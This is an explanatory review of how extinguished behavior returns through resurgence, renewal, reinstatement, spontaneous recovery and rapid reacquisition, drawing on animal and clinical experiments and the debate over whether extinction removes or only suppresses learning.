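# Why eliminated behavior comes back: resurgence, renewal, reinstatement and relapse

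## What extinction, replacement and the return of behavior mean

Resurgence, renewal, reinstatement, spontaneous recovery and rapid reacquisition are five ways in which behavior comes back after training or treatment has eliminated it. A rat stops pressing a lever once pressing no longer brings food, but starts again in a different cage. A child who had stopped hitting hits again at a grandparent's house. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, mostly in rats, pigeons and people, and a few recent experiments have tested for something similar in AI models. A central question in much of this work is whether the treatment removed what the animal or person had learned, or only kept it from showing.

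### Signals, actions and reinforcers

The experiments involve two kinds of learning. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a signal predicts an outcome. For example, if a tone repeatedly comes before a mild shock, the animal starts to freeze when it hears the tone. The shock arrives regardless of what the animal does. In operant learning, the animal's action produces the outcome, as when a rat presses a lever and receives a food pellet. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent, whether or not anyone intended that effect. A scolding therefore reinforces a child's shouting if the child shouts more because of it.

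Few actions are reinforced every time, and experimenters control how often this happens with a schedule, a rule for which responses earn the reinforcer. Ratio schedules count responses. A fixed-ratio 5 schedule delivers food after every fifth press, and a variable-ratio 5 schedule delivers it after a number of presses that varies around five. Interval schedules reinforce the first response after a wait. On a variable-interval 10-second schedule, the wait changes each time, say 4 seconds, then 17, then 9, with an average of 10. Presses during the wait have no effect. Since the rat cannot tell when the wait is over, it tends to press at a steady pace, and however fast it presses, it earns only about six pellets a minute. With a fixed 10-second wait, animals learn to pause after each pellet. The steady pace on the variable schedule makes a later fall or rise in pressing easier to see.

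Extinction means withholding the reinforcer that used to follow a learned action, or the outcome that used to follow a learned signal. Psychologists also use the word for the resulting decline in responding. Clinicians often combine extinction with differential reinforcement of an alternative, in which they withhold the reinforcer after the unwanted behavior (the target) and give it after some other behavior instead. When the alternative is a request for whatever the target used to obtain, the treatment is called functional communication training.

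### The three-phase experiment

Most studies of returning behavior use the same three-phase design. In phase 1, the experimenter reinforces the target behavior. In phase 2, the experimenter eliminates it, either by extinction alone or by extinction plus reinforcement of an alternative behavior. In phase 3, the experimenter changes one thing and counts target responses, still without reinforcing them, so new reinforcement cannot explain why the behavior came back.

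In *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) used the plan in its simplest form with 80 Mexican university students. The students defended the coast of Andalusia in a computer game by clicking on-screen keys to shoot down planes. For 12 trials, one key destroyed the plane on a variable-interval 2-second schedule, in which the wait varied between 1 and 3 seconds. For the next 24 trials, that key did nothing and a second key worked instead. Four test trials followed. Half the students took the test immediately and half after 48 hours. Within each half, the second key kept working for some students and stopped working for the others.

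This made four groups of 20 students, one of which experienced no change. Averaged over the four test trials, clicking on the old key rose in the three groups that experienced a change and stayed flat in the other. The results were less clear on the first test trial alone. Clicking rose slightly even in the unchanged group, and it did not reliably rise in the students whose only change was that the second key had stopped working. The researchers attribute the lack of a reliable rise to those students discovering the change only during that trial.

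### One child, five returns

An invented example helps distinguish the forms of return. A six-year-old boy hits his mother when she puts the tablet away, and she often gives it back. A therapist then sees him in a clinic playroom, where hitting never gets him the tablet but saying "tablet, please" always does. After three weeks, he asks for the tablet and no longer hits.

When the therapist moves the sessions to the family's living room and keeps the rules the same, the boy hits again. This is renewal, the return of behavior after a change of context. Context means the background in which learning happens, such as a place, the people in it, a task or even a bodily state. Researchers label the contexts of learning, extinction and testing with letters. Learning at home, extinction in the clinic and a test at home make an ABA design, and a test at his grandmother's house would make it ABC. In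 an AAB design, learning and extinction both happen at home and the test happens elsewhere. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002), a review of the animal evidence, reports that ABA renewal is stronger than ABC renewal and that AAB renewal is the hardest to detect. ABC renewal may still be more informative, because the boy never got a tablet by hitting at his grandmother's. If he hits there, leaving the clinic was enough to bring the hitting back.

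Suppose instead that the family goes away for two weeks, with no tablet and no sessions. Back in the same playroom with the same therapist, the boy hits in the first few minutes. Because only time has passed, this is called spontaneous recovery. Bouton treats elapsed time as a kind of context, which would make spontaneous recovery a special case of renewal. The experiments still differ, since those on spontaneous recovery add a delay and keep the same room, while those on renewal change the room without a delay.

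Reinstatement is the return of a behavior after the reinforcer is given freely. Suppose someone hands the boy the tablet for no reason. When it next goes back on the shelf, he hits, although hitting had nothing to do with getting it. This example doesn't fit perfectly, because he had been getting the tablet by asking throughout treatment. A clean test would use extinction alone, so that nobody gave him the tablet for weeks, and then someone would give it to him regardless of what he did.

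In rapid reacquisition, hitting is reinforced again. A babysitter who does not know the rules gives in, and by the end of the afternoon the boy hits as often as he ever did, though the habit took months to form the first time. The phase 3 rule that the target earns no reinforcer no longer holds, so the return of hitting is no surprise. The important measure is how quickly the boy relearns hitting compared with how quickly he first learned it.

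Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, define resurgence as an increase in a suppressed target behavior after conditions worsen for a more recently reinforced alternative. Rewards for the alternative may stop completely, or just become rarer or smaller. For example, in the usual playroom, the therapist starts answering "not now" to one request after another, and the boy, after asking repeatedly, hits. This can happen without a new place, delay, gift or babysitter. Families encounter resurgence early because, as *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* notes, children who have learned to ask often ask very frequently, or when a caregiver cannot give them what they asked for.

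In ordinary life, these changes can happen together. When the boy comes home from a holiday to a busy parent, he faces the change of place, the delay and the refused request all at once. If he then hits, it may be a lapse, which fades if treatment continues, or a relapse, which is severe and prolonged. Brown (2025) draws this distinction in *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"*.

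### Removal and suppression

Two hypotheses could explain what phase 2 does to the boy. Under the removal hypothesis, treatment destroys the learning behind the behavior, so he no longer connects hitting with the tablet. Under the suppression hypothesis, he still makes that connection, but newer learning keeps him from hitting, perhaps the knowledge that hitting does not work in this room or that asking works better.

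If treatment completely removes the old learning, he should behave like a child who never hit for a tablet. A new room, a two-week break, a free tablet or a run of refusals should produce no more hitting from him than from that child, and the babysitter's mistake should take as long to rebuild the habit as it took to form originally. If treatment only suppresses the learning, hitting in particular should return when the suppression weakens. Treatment could also weaken the old learning and suppress what is left. Hitting would then return at a lower level than before treatment, although a small return could equally mean that the test lifted only part of the suppression.

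A single well-controlled experiment in which eliminated behavior returns refutes the hypothesis that the original learning was completely removed. If the behavior doesn't return, that is only weak evidence for removal, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong condition.

At the end of treatment, both hypotheses predict no hitting. A count of responses cannot go below zero, so once it reaches zero it can't show anything more about what the boy has kept. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had already encountered this problem with dogs. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes a lecture demonstration in which he sounded a metronome that a dog had learned to associate with food, 30 seconds at a time, and gave no food. The dog's saliva fell to 3 drops and took 13 seconds to start. After he had lectured for another 23 minutes, the same sound produced 6 drops, starting after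 5 seconds.

Extinction was only partial in that dog. But Pavlov also reported that extinction continues after the saliva has stopped, which he called "silent extinction beyond the zero". Further unrewarded signals deepened the extinction, though they had no visible effect at the time, and he could measure its depth by how long the reflex took to recover. So two dogs that both give no saliva may differ in how deeply the reflex is extinguished. Pavlov thought that recovery ruled out permanent destruction of the reflex, and concluded that extinction was a form of inhibition, an active process that holds the reflex back.

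Researchers often take both return without retraining and fast relearning as signs that old learning has survived, but these are different tests. In the first, the behavior has to reappear without reinforcement. In the second, the experimenter trains the behavior again and looks for savings, which means faster learning than the first time. *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice* reports a typical case of savings. Nine mice had learned to blink at a signal, and within three extinction sessions they blinked on fewer than 5% of trials. When training resumed, they were back above 50% within one to three sessions, faster than in the original training.

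Savings like these suggest that something survived, but they do not show what. An animal that has been trained before also knows the apparatus and how the task generally works, and that alone could speed up relearning. A fair comparison therefore needs animals with the same experience of everything except the target behavior.

One of the two signs can also occur without the other. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* reports experiments in which people adapted their movements, went through 40 or 800 trials that washed the adaptation out, and then adapted again. They adapted faster the second time, but the gain was entirely in a component of the adaptation that fades quickly. The component that lasts came back no faster than it had first appeared. Movement adaptation is quite different from hitting or lever pressing, so this result is more a reason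 for caution than a finding about extinction.

The opposite mismatch does come from extinction research. In fear conditioning, Bouton found that relearning after many extinction trials can be slower than the original learning, even when other tests confirm that the original learning is still there. He thinks this happens because the animal still retrieves what it learned in extinction, and relearning was faster when he moved the animals to another context. Judging by relearning speed alone, one would have wrongly concluded that the original learning was gone.

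### Unlearning as a theory, and the naming of resurgence

Despite Pavlov's argument, later theorists still treated extinction as unlearning. The best-known example is the model Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, in which an animal adjusts the strength of each signal after every trial according to how far the outcome differed from what it expected. If a tone keeps sounding and no shock follows, these adjustments gradually reduce the tone's strength to zero. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this prediction the model's main weakness and the idea behind it widely discredited.

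That verdict is a bit harsh. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, point out that the model predicts pure unlearning only if the theorist leaves the room out of the list of signals, and that the 1972 paper included it. When the room is included, it becomes a safety signal during extinction and absorbs part of the correction. Fear then reaches zero while the tone keeps some of its strength, so the fear returns when the animal hears the tone elsewhere. The same equation therefore predicts either full removal or partial suppression, depending on what the theorist assumes the animal notices.

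Resurgence got its name about half a century after Pavlov's book, partly by accident. Around 1980 Robert Epstein, working with the behaviorist B. F. Skinner at Harvard, had two pigeons that pecked at a moving spot of light because it came just before food. He then delivered the food and the spot independently of each other, and the pecking nearly stopped. To eliminate the last few pecks, he disconnected the feeder. Epstein (2015) recalls in *On the Rediscovery of the Principle of Resurgence* that about ten minutes into the session one pigeon began to peck fast and steadily, and the other soon followed. He suspected an equipment fault but found none. Epstein and Skinner (1980), in *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, reported nearly 200 pecks a minute from each bird and had no explanation.

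In 1981, Epstein proposed that the free food had been reinforcing whatever else the birds happened to be doing, so when it stopped, those other behaviors had to die away before pecking came back. He published a more direct test in 1983 and summarized it in *Extinction-Induced Resurgence* (Epstein, 1985). Six pigeons learned to peck one of two keys for food, went through extinction, and then received food 20 times for something else, such as raising a wing. When that stopped producing food too, all six went back to the key that had once produced it. Only one bird pecked the other key, which had never produced food, and it did so once. That rules out agitation alone as the cause, since an agitated pigeon would have had no reason to prefer the old key.

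Resurgence was observed before it was named. St. Peter traces perhaps the earliest operant demonstration to a 1951 study by Carey of lever pressing in rats. Before that, in 1934, Clark Hull trained rats to run down a 20-foot alley for food and then a 40-foot one. When he withheld the food, they tended to stop at the 20-foot mark. This is weak evidence because, as Epstein notes, some of the rats had been stopping halfway even while the food was still there. By the early 1980s, Epstein could not find the principle in any of the textbooks he checked. His own version states that when recently reinforced behavior is no longer reinforced, behavior that was reinforced earlier in similar circumstances tends to recur. This is purely descriptive, and he conceded that it "in no sense explains why" the behavior recurs.

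## Animal experiments on changed places, elapsed time and returning rewards

Unlike resurgence, the other four kinds of return do not require an alternative behavior. Experimenters have mostly studied them in rats that learn one thing and then lose it through extinction alone.

### Controls for a change of box

A rat that learned to press a lever in box A and stopped pressing during extinction in box B may press again when returned to A. But it might have pressed more that day in any box, because a night had passed since the last extinction session. An ABA experiment therefore needs an ABB comparison, in which rats have the same training and extinction but stay in B for the test. ABC is also compared with ABB, and AAB is compared with AAA. Some experimenters use separate groups. Others use each rat as its own control by testing it in both boxes, with half the rats tested first in the extinction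 box.

The boxes can also differ in ways unrelated to extinction. For example, one lever may be easier to press than another. Experimenters therefore swap the boxes' roles, so that the box that serves as A for half the rats serves as B for the rest. They usually also let the rats explore every box beforehand, because novelty alone might change the rats' behavior.

Bouton and Bolles published one of the first reports of renewal in 1979. Their rats learned in one box that a tone came before a shock, and then heard the tone without shocks in a second box until they no longer reacted to it. When they were returned to the first box, they feared the tone again. Bouton and King (1983) trained and tested all their rats in box A, but half went through extinction there and half in an equally familiar box B. In the final test, the rats that had extinction in A showed little fear, while those that had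 it in B showed a lot.

The effect is very reliable on the first tone. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues ran an ABA and an ABC experiment with 32 rats each and measured how long the rats froze. Half the rats began extinction one day after learning the fear and half began 27 days after, which made no detectable difference to renewal. When the first test tone sounded, 30 of the 32 rats in the ABA experiment froze more in A than in B, and 29 of the 32 in the ABC experiment froze more in C than in B. But the tests themselves were further extinction, and the difference between the boxes lasted only three tones in the ABA experiment and two in the ABC experiment.

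A rat might also freeze more in A because A itself frightens it, whatever sound is playing. To check this, Charles and colleagues taught the ABA rats to fear a click in a third box and then played the click in A and in B. The rats froze about equally in both. So the difference in their reaction to the tone probably came from what they had learned about the tone in each box, and not from a general sense that A was dangerous or B was safe. (The rats had also spent time in A without shocks during the extinction phase, which may have helped.)

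### Renewal of lever pressing

By 2011, several laboratories had found ABA renewal in rats that pressed levers for food, heroin, cocaine or alcohol, but there was much less evidence for ABC and AAB renewal. The ABA results left the cause of renewal unclear, because box A could bring the pressing back by reminding the rat that pressing once produced food, or by making it expect food and become more active. ABC and AAB tests avoid this problem because pressing has never produced anything in the test box.

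Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) tested all three designs in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*. In their first experiment, 32 rats pressed a lever for pellets in box A on a variable-interval 30-second schedule, in five daily half-hour sessions. Pressing earned nothing in the next four sessions, which 16 rats had in box B and the other 16 in box A. The boxes differed in walls, floor and smell (pine cleaner or lemon). On the last day, each rat spent 10 minutes in each box with the lever present, still without pellets.

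The ABA rats pressed more than ten times as much in A as in B, while the AAB rats pressed 67% more in B than in A. These ratios depend heavily on how little the rats pressed in the extinction box, but the ABA rats also pressed more than the AAB rats when both were outside it. Although AAB renewal was much smaller than ABA renewal, all 16 rats in each group pressed more outside the extinction box than inside it.

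In a separate ABC experiment, 15 of 16 rats pressed more in C than in B, but this increase was also fairly small. One likely reason is that a change of box weakens the original learning too. During extinction in the first experiment, the rats that had moved to B pressed less than those that stayed in A. An AAB or ABC test therefore removes the rat from the place where it learned to stop, which increases pressing, but also from the place where it learned to press, which reduces it.

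Longer extinction did not prevent renewal. Bouton and colleagues gave 16 rats four extinction sessions and another 16 rats twelve, all in A. The rats with twelve sessions pressed less overall in the tests, but 14 of them still pressed more in B than in A, compared with 13 of the rats with four sessions. The size of the increase did not differ reliably between the groups.

A fourth experiment tested whether ABA renewal depends on the link between box A and food. During the extinction phase, 16 rats spent four extra periods in A, with no lever and no food, for every extinction session in B. This should have taught them that A no longer meant food. The extra periods made no detectable difference. All 16 rats pressed more in A than in B, as did all 16 rats that had no extra periods in A.

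Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton (2011), in *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal*, found that more lever training before extinction strengthened both ABA and ABC renewal. Training in several boxes also strengthened ABC renewal. This is a problem for anyone hoping to apply these results outside the laboratory, where people have often practiced an unwanted behavior for years and in many places.

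Rats that work for alcohol behave similarly. In *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake*, rats tested a week after extinction responded more in the training box than in the extinction box. Rats that had received the drug atomoxetine during extinction responded less than the others in both boxes, but the difference between the boxes remained. Longer extinction in the 2011 experiments also reduced total responding without eliminating the effect of location.

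### The disagreement over AAB renewal

Outside a few laboratories, experiments have often failed to find AAB renewal. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues, 2020) lists 16 earlier studies of renewal with food, sucrose, alcohol or drugs as the reward. The totals below come from counting the entries in that list.

| Design | Comparison | Studies that tested it | Studies that found renewal |
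|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | ABB | 15 | 15 |
| ABC | ABB | 9 | 9 (one with sucrose but not alcohol) |
| AAB | AAA | 11 | 5 |

Most failures to find AAB renewal come from experiments on actions, where only two of seven studies found it, both from Bouton's group. None of the three that used heroin or cocaine found it.

Khoo and colleagues then ran all three designs themselves, with 36 rats trained on alcohol and 33 on sucrose. The rats learned that one of two sounds, a white noise or a clicker, came before a small amount of liquid in a port. The researchers counted how often the rats put their heads into the port during the sound and subtracted the count from the 10 seconds before it. After 12 extinction sessions, 19 of the 23 rats in the ABA design responded more in the training box than in the extinction box. In the ABC design, 15 of 23 responded more in a third box than in the extinction box,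 but the difference just missed statistical significance. In the AAB design, only 6 of 23 rats responded more in the new box and 16 responded less, a drop that was statistically significant among the alcohol rats.

Khoo and colleagues point to a difference in procedure that may explain the disagreement. Before any lever training, Bouton's group had given the rats free pellets in both boxes to teach them where the food arrived. An AAB rat then spent several sessions in A without food, but did not see B again until the test. It may have pressed more in B because it still associated B with food. Khoo and colleagues had let their rats explore the boxes without giving them any liquid there.

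Bouton and colleagues had considered this possibility and doubted it mattered much, because the extra visits to A in their fourth experiment had not weakened renewal. That is only indirect evidence, since the visits were to box A in an ABA design. The obvious experiment would be to give free pellets in B to only half the rats in an AAB design.

Some evidence of renewal comes from experiments without food. Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux (2021), in *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, taught 48 rats to avoid a shock by running to the other side of a divided box when a sound came on. Each rat learned this with a tone and a noise, and each test box was the extinction box for one sound but not the other. The rats ran more when they heard a sound outside its extinction box, with an average of 4.3 crossings against 3.2 inside it. Finding one box more dangerous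 would not explain this difference, because it would have made the rats run more there in response to both sounds. The researchers found no difference in strength between ABA, AAB and ABC renewal, but the overall effect was so small that they could easily have missed one.

Other explanations for the failures do not hold up very well. Bouton and colleagues suggested that testing each rat in both boxes might be more sensitive than comparing groups, but Khoo and colleagues tested their rats in both boxes and still found no AAB renewal. The amount of extinction may partly explain the failures, since Tamai and Nakajima (2000) eliminated AAB renewal of fear by extending extinction. However, tripling the amount of extinction did not eliminate AAB renewal of lever pressing. Leaving the extinction context seems able to bring a behavior back by itself, which ABC renewal also supports. It is less certain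 whether it usually does so when learning and extinction took place in the same room.

### Renewal of where a rat presses

Most renewal experiments only count responses. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, also recorded where the responses occurred, using boxes with five levers in a row. In the first experiment, six rats earned condensed milk by pressing the middle lever in context A. The rats then had six extinction sessions in context B and six more back in context A.

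During training the rats pressed the middle lever between 3 and 20 times a minute, and by the end of extinction most pressed it less than once every two minutes. Five of the six pressed it more in their first session back in A, but at no more than about a quarter of their training rate. The increase was not statistically reliable for the first session alone, but it was when the researchers compared the average of the first two test sessions with that of the last two extinction sessions.

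To see how widely the presses were spread, the researchers calculated

U = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the proportion of presses on each lever. U is 0 if a rat presses only one lever and about 2.3 if it presses all five equally. It rose in every rat during extinction, as the rats tried levers that they had mostly ignored before. They also ranked the levers by how much each rat pressed them and compared the rankings between phases. For all six rats, the ranking in the first test session was closer to the ranking at the end of training than to the one at the end of extinction. So the rats did not just become more active and press at random.

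In the second experiment, any lever could produce milk, and six other rats developed their own preferences. One mostly pressed the lever at the far left, and another the one at the far right. When they returned to A, five of the six pressed their old favorite the most. The match with training was looser than in the first experiment, and only four of the six rats ranked the levers in an order closer to that of training than to that of late extinction.

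This is suggestive evidence that a particular pattern of behavior can survive extinction, along with a general tendency to respond, but it has weaknesses. A ranking of five levers is a crude measure, especially when the rat presses only a few times. In the first experiment, U did not reliably fall again in the test, so by that measure the presses remained spread out. The rats had also kept pressing the middle lever most through much of extinction, so the old pattern never completely disappeared. There was no ABB group to show what the rats would have done after another day in B.

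### Elapsed time

Paskewitz and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Quirk that shows spontaneous recovery. Rats learned to fear a signal and then went through extinction in the same box. Separate groups waited in their home cages for between 0 and 14 days before the test. Rats that waited longer showed more fear.

Using separate groups matters because each test is also an extinction session, so testing the same rats every few days would have hidden some of the recovery. Fear can still come back after an earlier test, however. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, the researchers tested rats the day after extinction and again 7 to 28 days later, and concluded that extinction had suppressed the fear only temporarily.

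Bouton argues that elapsed time is a kind of context because the animal's surroundings and internal state drift even when the box stays the same. *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, a 2006 review by Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, gives several reasons to believe this. One is that a brief visual cue reduces spontaneous recovery if it appears between extinction trials and again just before the test, as a reminder of extinction. A similar cue also reduces renewal. Another reason is that the two effects add up, so rats that experience both a delay and a new box respond more than rats that experience only one.

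The reminder is the better evidence, because the effects of two unrelated causes could also add up. But it isn't conclusive, since a good reminder of extinction might help with any kind of forgetting.

The theory also applies to much shorter times. If the gap between trials is part of the context, changing it should bring back some responding. Bouton and García-Gutiérrez (2006) found, as predicted, that rats whose extinction trials came 4 minutes apart responded again after a 16-minute break, while rats used to 16-minute gaps did not. But rats used to 16-minute gaps also showed no recovery after a 4-minute break, although the gap had changed just as much. Time does seem to be part of what the rats learn, but it does not work quite like a physical context.

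### Free shocks and free food

Pavlov had already seen reinstatement, but Rescorla and Heth (1975) gave the effect its modern name. They reversed much of the effect of extinction by giving rats the original shock without the signal. Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, repeated the finding and reported the figures in more detail.

Their rats pressed a bar for food and paused when they were afraid. The researchers measured this fear with a suppression ratio, A/(A + B), where A is the rate of pressing during the signal and B is the rate just before it. A ratio of 0 means that the rat stops pressing completely, and 0.5 means that the signal makes no difference. In one of their experiments, 24 rats learned to fear a two-minute tone and then heard it without shocks for four days. In one group, the average ratio at the end of extinction was 0.44, so the rats hardly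 reacted. These rats then received four shocks without the tone. When the tone next sounded, the ratio was 0.18, and it rose to 0.34 the time after that.

Rats in another group, which had received the same shocks, showed almost no fear of a light that had never come before a shock (0.43). The return of fear was therefore specific to a signal that had been paired with shock, rather than a general nervousness caused by the shocks. This experiment had no group that went without the extra shocks, but earlier studies had found that fear did not return without them.

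Researchers have disagreed about why a free shock has this effect. Rescorla and Heth thought that extinction weakens the animal's memory of the shock, as well as the link between the tone and the shock, and that a new shock refreshes this memory. Bouton's explanation is that the rat comes to associate the shock with the box, and that expecting danger there brings back its fear of the tone. If Bouton is right, the location of the shock should matter, and it did in several experiments reported in the 2006 review. Shocks in an unrelated box produced no reinstatement, and neither did shocks in the test box if the rats then spent enough time there without further shocks.

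Other results show that this explanation is incomplete. In *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002), Westbrook and colleagues gave rats the shock in the extinction box and then tested them in a different one. Fear of the tone returned in the different box too, and spending time in the extinction box without shocks reduced it. They suggested that the rats had come to associate the tone with the extinction box during extinction. On this account, after the rats were shocked in that box, the tone reminded them of the box, which reminded them of the shock.

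Rescorla and Cunningham's main result is also hard to explain by fear of the box alone. They presented a frightening light without shocks in the hour before testing the tone, and this removed most of the reinstated fear. A light that the rats did not fear had no such effect. Both groups spent that hour in the same box, so it should have become equally safe for both.

A 1984 experiment by Bouton may be the most useful test of whether the old learning survives. He compared two signals that rats feared equally little. One had once frightened them more but had been partly extinguished, while the other had only ever been weakly trained. He then gave the rats shocks in the test box without any signal, and fear rose only for the partly extinguished signal. The shocks exposed a difference in what the rats had learned about the two signals that their earlier behavior had not shown.

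Free food can bring back lever pressing that has gone through extinction. Extra time in the box without food reduces this effect.

### Relearning when the reward works again

Nearly all the tests so far withheld the reinforcer. Bouton and colleagues (2011) point out that a smoker who returns to an old setting and lights a cigarette does receive it. The cigarette has its usual effect, so it immediately reinforces the renewed smoking.

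Santini (2001) notes that Pavlov had already seen faster relearning after extinction. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* compared the effect of the same number of training trials on animals learning for the first time and animals relearning after extinction. Familiarity with the box also complicates this comparison, because time spent in a box before any shocks can change which brain areas an animal needs to learn to fear it.

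Relearning is not always fast. For example, animals relearned fear slowly after many extinction trials. Bouton and colleagues attribute these differences in speed to the animal's memory of the last few trials. During the original training, one reinforced trial usually followed another, whereas during extinction one unreinforced trial followed another. The first reinforced trials of retraining therefore resemble the original training and help the animal remember it. In line with this, relearning is especially likely to be fast when the original training was long.

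This explanation predicts that occasionally reinforcing the behavior during extinction should slow relearning, because a reinforced trial is then no longer a clear sign that the old arrangement is back. Bouton's group found this first with signals and then with lever pressing, where relearning was often slower after occasional pellets than after plain extinction. Because the rats given occasional pellets had earned more food for pressing, their slower relearning is hard to interpret as a sign that they had lost more of the original learning.

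### How much survives, and in what form

The size of a return does not reliably show how much of the original learning has survived. Bouton and King found that renewed fear was weaker than the fear of rats that had never gone through extinction. This need not mean that the rats had lost part of the original learning, just as it need not when a boy hits less than he did before treatment. Some of what the rats learned in the extinction box may have carried over to the test box and reduced their fear there too. This ambiguity is one reason researchers have looked for answers in the brain.

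The length of the test also affects the result. In the ABC experiment by Charles and colleagues, 29 rats showed renewal on the first tone, but 21 did when the researchers averaged over all five tones.

Even if a rat's lever pressing returned to its old rate after extinction, the rate alone would not show whether the rat was pressing for the food or out of habit. A rat that presses because it wants the food presses less once it has lost its taste for it, but after long training a rat may press from habit and keep pressing anyway. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments in which Steinfeld and Bouton asked whether an extinguished habit returns as a habit in a new context. The review argues more broadly that habits are less permanent than they seem and that a change of context can help turn a habit back into a deliberate action,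 so a rat could return to its old rate of pressing for a different reason.

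## Laboratory experiments in which the replacement behavior stops paying

Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath reported in 1970 that when a lever stopped producing food, rats gave it up sooner if a second lever started to produce food. When the second lever also stopped producing food, these rats went back to pressing the first, unlike rats that had gone through extinction without a second lever. Trask, Schepers and Bouton (2015), in *Context Change Explains Resurgence After the Extinction of Operant Behavior*, count this among the earliest demonstrations of resurgence, although Leitenberg's group did not call it that.

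Nineteen years earlier, Carey (1951), in *Reinstatement of Previously Learned Responses Under Conditions of Extinction*, had studied something similar in 12 albino rats and called it "regression", a term borrowed from Freud. Epstein notes that most laboratory studies of regression used punishment to bring back earlier behavior. Carey used extinction instead.

Leitenberg's group suggested that resurgence happens because a rat busy with the second lever may never press the first enough to learn that it no longer works. If so, resurgence would be little evidence of whether extinction removes learning, because the rats would hardly have had any extinction.

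Epstein's six pigeons are hard to explain by a lack of practice at extinction. They had 1 to 12 one-hour extinction sessions before they learned the alternative, and they still resumed pecking the old key 21 to 195 seconds after the last food. Rats often get plenty of extinction too. Trask and colleagues mention a group that pressed the old lever an average of 597 times in its first treatment session and later showed strong resurgence. In *Mechanisms of resurgence of an extinguished instrumental behavior* (Winterbauer and Bouton, 2010), one alternative earned so little food that rats gave up the old lever more slowly than rats with no alternative, yet they still pressed it more in the test. A lack of practice might still contribute when the alternative produces food so often that the rat hardly leaves it.

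### The procedure in a pigeon, ten rats and a boy

Epstein closely observed one pigeon with three lit keys in front of it. At first only the right key produced food, about once a minute. Then only the center key did, and by the tenth one-hour session the bird no longer pecked the right key.

In the next session, no key produced food. For 40 minutes the bird pecked the center key quickly and ignored the right one. As its pecking on the center key began to slow, it turned to the right key and pecked it nearly 900 times in the last 20 minutes. It pecked the left key, which had never produced food, 7 times in the whole hour. Three other birds also went back to their old keys.

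Current rat experiments follow much the same plan with more animals and longer phases. In the 2025 experiment by Shahan and colleagues, ten rats received the standard treatment. (The other groups were used to test whether alternating sessions with and without reinforcement could prevent resurgence.) After four sessions in which pellets arrived whatever the rats did, the ten rats had 25 daily half-hour sessions with one lever, and pressing it produced pellets on a variable-interval 10-second schedule. By the end they were pressing it about 47 times a minute.

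A second lever then appeared and produced pellets on the same schedule for 13 sessions, while the first produced none. A press on the new lever could not produce a pellet within three seconds of a press on the old one. Otherwise, a rat that pressed the old lever and then the new one might have received food immediately, which could have reinforced the whole sequence and kept the rat pressing the old lever. Pressing on the old lever was low by the thirteenth session. In the next session, neither lever produced pellets, and pressing on the old one rose sharply. The test continued for seven sessions.

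*The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* (Romani, 2025) reports the average rates at which children pressed colored buttons on a tablet in all three phases. One child, Diego, was a 14-year-old autistic boy whose favorite reward was 20 seconds of YouTube. Each session lasted five minutes, not counting the time he spent watching.

Diego began with a red button that produced videos and a green button that did nothing. He pressed red 14.3 times a minute and green 7.6 times. After at least five steady sessions, Romani switched the buttons so that only green produced videos. Diego's presses on red fell to 0.24 a minute, about one per session, and his presses on green rose to 22.4. He earned roughly one video a minute in both phases. Once neither button worked, he pressed red 42.2 times a minute on average, about three times as fast as when it had produced videos.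 After five sessions he had stopped.

### Ruling out a general rise in activity

Diego's presses on the green button also rose during the test, to 60.7 a minute, so he may just have been pressing everything more out of frustration. But when he went through the same phases with two other buttons and LEGO, a reward he liked less, a burst of pressing did not by itself take him back to the older button. After the LEGO stopped, he pressed the newer button 71.7 times a minute but the older one only 5.0 times, about as often as during treatment. A third button that had never produced anything would have been a better test.

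Many animal experiments, including Epstein's, have a control lever or key that has never produced a reward. Winterbauer and Bouton point out that, besides causing frustration, the loss of an alternative leaves the animal with time to fill, which might increase any behavior. But that too should increase pressing on the control lever, and Epstein's bird hardly touched its control key.

An inactive lever does not rule out spontaneous recovery, however, because a night usually passes between the last treatment session and the test, and time away from extinction brings back the old response in particular. Some experiments therefore include a group whose alternative response is still rewarded, such as the unchanged group in the computer game by Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues. Shahan's experiment had no such group, since every rat lost the alternative's reward. But the rats had already gone through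 12 nights between treatment sessions, and their pressing on the old lever had fallen over that period, which is some evidence against spontaneous recovery.

A group given extinction alone shows whether the old response would have come back without any history of an alternative. In Leitenberg's experiments, it did not. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the other animals suddenly lose their food on the day of the test, while nothing changes for the extinction-only group. But resurgence is supposed to depend on this sudden loss, so the hypothesis predicts a difference between the groups.

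Resurgence may not require the loss of a behavior that works. Winterbauer and Bouton gave some rats pellets for every ten presses on the second lever. Other rats received pellets at the same rate under an interval schedule, and a third group received them whether or not they pressed. Trask and colleagues report that all three groups showed strong resurgence, with no detectable difference between them. This agrees with Epstein's guess about his first two pigeons, which had also received food regardless of what they did. Losing the food seems to matter more than losing the action that earned it. Pigeons that had earned food with an alternative response showed no resurgence when the food kept coming but no longer depended on what they did.

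### What comes back

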